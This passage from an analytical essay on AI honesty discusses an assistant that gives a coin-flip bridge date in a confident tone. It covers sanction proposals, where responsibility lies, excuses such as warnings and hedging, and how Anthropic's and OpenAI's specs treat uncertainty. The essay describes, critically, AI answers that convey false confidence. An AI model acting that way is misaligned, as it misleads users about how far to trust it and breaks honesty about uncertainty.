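where a larger a puts more weight on blatant falsehoods. If a is 3, a claim with an accuracy score of .5 counts as .125 and an obvious falsehood counts as 1, so eight coin-flip dates weigh as much as one obvious falsehood. Evans and colleagues want sanctions to fall mainly on severe cases. But confident guesses are likely to be far more common than blatant falsehoods, and a rule aimed at the worst statements could leave most of the harm from implied confidence untouched.

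They would hold the developer responsible if the system wasn't built to say true things, and whoever deployed or instructed it if those instructions caused the falsehood. If an outside source misled a system that had good reason to trust it, nobody would deserve a sanction. In the bridge case, the developer would normally be responsible, but the blame would shift towards a travel company if it had told the assistant never to express doubt.

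### Reasons to excuse the answer

The main argument against calling the bridge answer dishonest is that the model has no beliefs or intentions, so nobody deceived anyone. Evans and colleagues reply that the harm is the same either way. That is a good reason to regulate such answers but not to call them dishonest, because only an agent can be dishonest. Nickel, quoted by Williams and Bayne, suggests that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

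Responsibility for the date is hard to place, since no one at the company had ever thought about the bridge, but employees did choose what to reward in training and whether to check if hedges matched accuracy. Drivers can complain to the manufacturer about a fuel gauge that always reads "full" without first settling whether the gauge is lying. A company that hasn't checked whether its assistant's tone is informative is careless, and if it knows the tone isn't informative but keeps it because customers like it, it is misleading them in the ordinary sense.

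A second defence is that readers share responsibility, because most know that chatbots make mistakes and can ask whether the model is sure. Evans and colleagues value such follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user could ask, for example, "Would I change my mind after a day's research?" The method works only if the system doesn't defend its earlier mistakes, so they propose testing whether it does.

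Readers also have to suspect a problem before they ask, and a detailed answer makes them less likely to suspect one, as the experiment with Theta showed. A historian who prints the date without checking it deserves some of the blame, but a tourist who repeats it to a friend deserves very little, because nothing in the reply distinguished it from a reliable one.

Companies can also point to product notices that the AI can make mistakes. General warnings seem to do little, and they apply equally to an answer with 99% confidence and one with 50%. If a grocer knows which cartons of milk are probably sour but shelves them with the rest under a sign that some milk may be sour, the sign is true but doesn't tell customers which cartons to avoid. The comparison is unfair to a developer who can't tell which answers are doubtful. Resampling, one way to find them, takes a lot of compute and misses errors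 that a model repeats. This excuse becomes weaker as better estimates take less compute.

The most serious objection is that constant hedging would also misinform people. If an assistant hedged every answer, readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which answers were less reliable, and they might reject answers that deserved trust. Liang and colleagues even count vague qualifiers as a form of bullshit, such as "may" and "some" in a claim about a product's benefits. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their standard could encourage caveats, because a less confident statement is always less likely to count as negligent. They expect users' irritation to prevent this, and point out that an occasional caveat stands out more.

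User irritation is a poor safeguard, however, because people's preferences already seem to push against warranted hedges as well as needless ones. A better reply is that the objection supports matching confidence to evidence, not sounding sure. The assistant could keep a plain style for well-supported answers and change it for the bridge. It could do this without a hedge by saying "The bridge opened in the late 1880s," which is true and has a probability of .8 on the model's own figures because it covers both 1887 and 1889.

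### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and both cover uncertainty as part of honesty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should be calibrated about its confidence and avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements. The bridge answer is poorly calibrated whatever caused it, since its plain tone conveys much more than 50% confidence. The principle on false impressions applies less clearly, because it covers attempts to create them, and a tone left over from training isn't obviously an attempt.

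Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, which users and developers could override only explicitly. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, a weak default that context could override without anyone asking. The bridge answer probably doesn't break the rule against lying, so only the weaker guideline applied to it. A later version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, which treats it as a safety measure as well as a matter of honesty.

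In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value requires models to be truthful about their knowledge, actions and uncertainty.

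A model that states a date as settled when it is only about 50% sure is not being truthful about its uncertainty, if tone counts as a statement about uncertainty. Defining honesty as being truthful about uncertainty leaves open whether tone counts. If only explicit claims count, the answer is honest, because the model never claimed to be sure. Human agency gives a separate reason to object to unwarranted confidence. OpenAI defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and a user who can't tell a guess from a fact can't sensibly choose what to check.

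The same update removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. This could conflict with honesty about uncertainty, because people often prefer answers that sound sure. But OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively and not tell users what they seem to want to hear. If that principle applies to tone as well as opinions, a user's preference for brisk answers wouldn't justify a brisk guess about the bridge.

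Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the gap has widened. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows rules, but only if the rules name the behaviour. A model trained to care about leaving people with an accurate picture might extend that care to its tone without a specific rule, though it would be harder to show that any one answer fell short.

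Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The company is testing new ways to teach the values in training. A useful test of implied confidence would be to collect plain answers given at 50% and 95% confidence and see whether readers can tell them apart.
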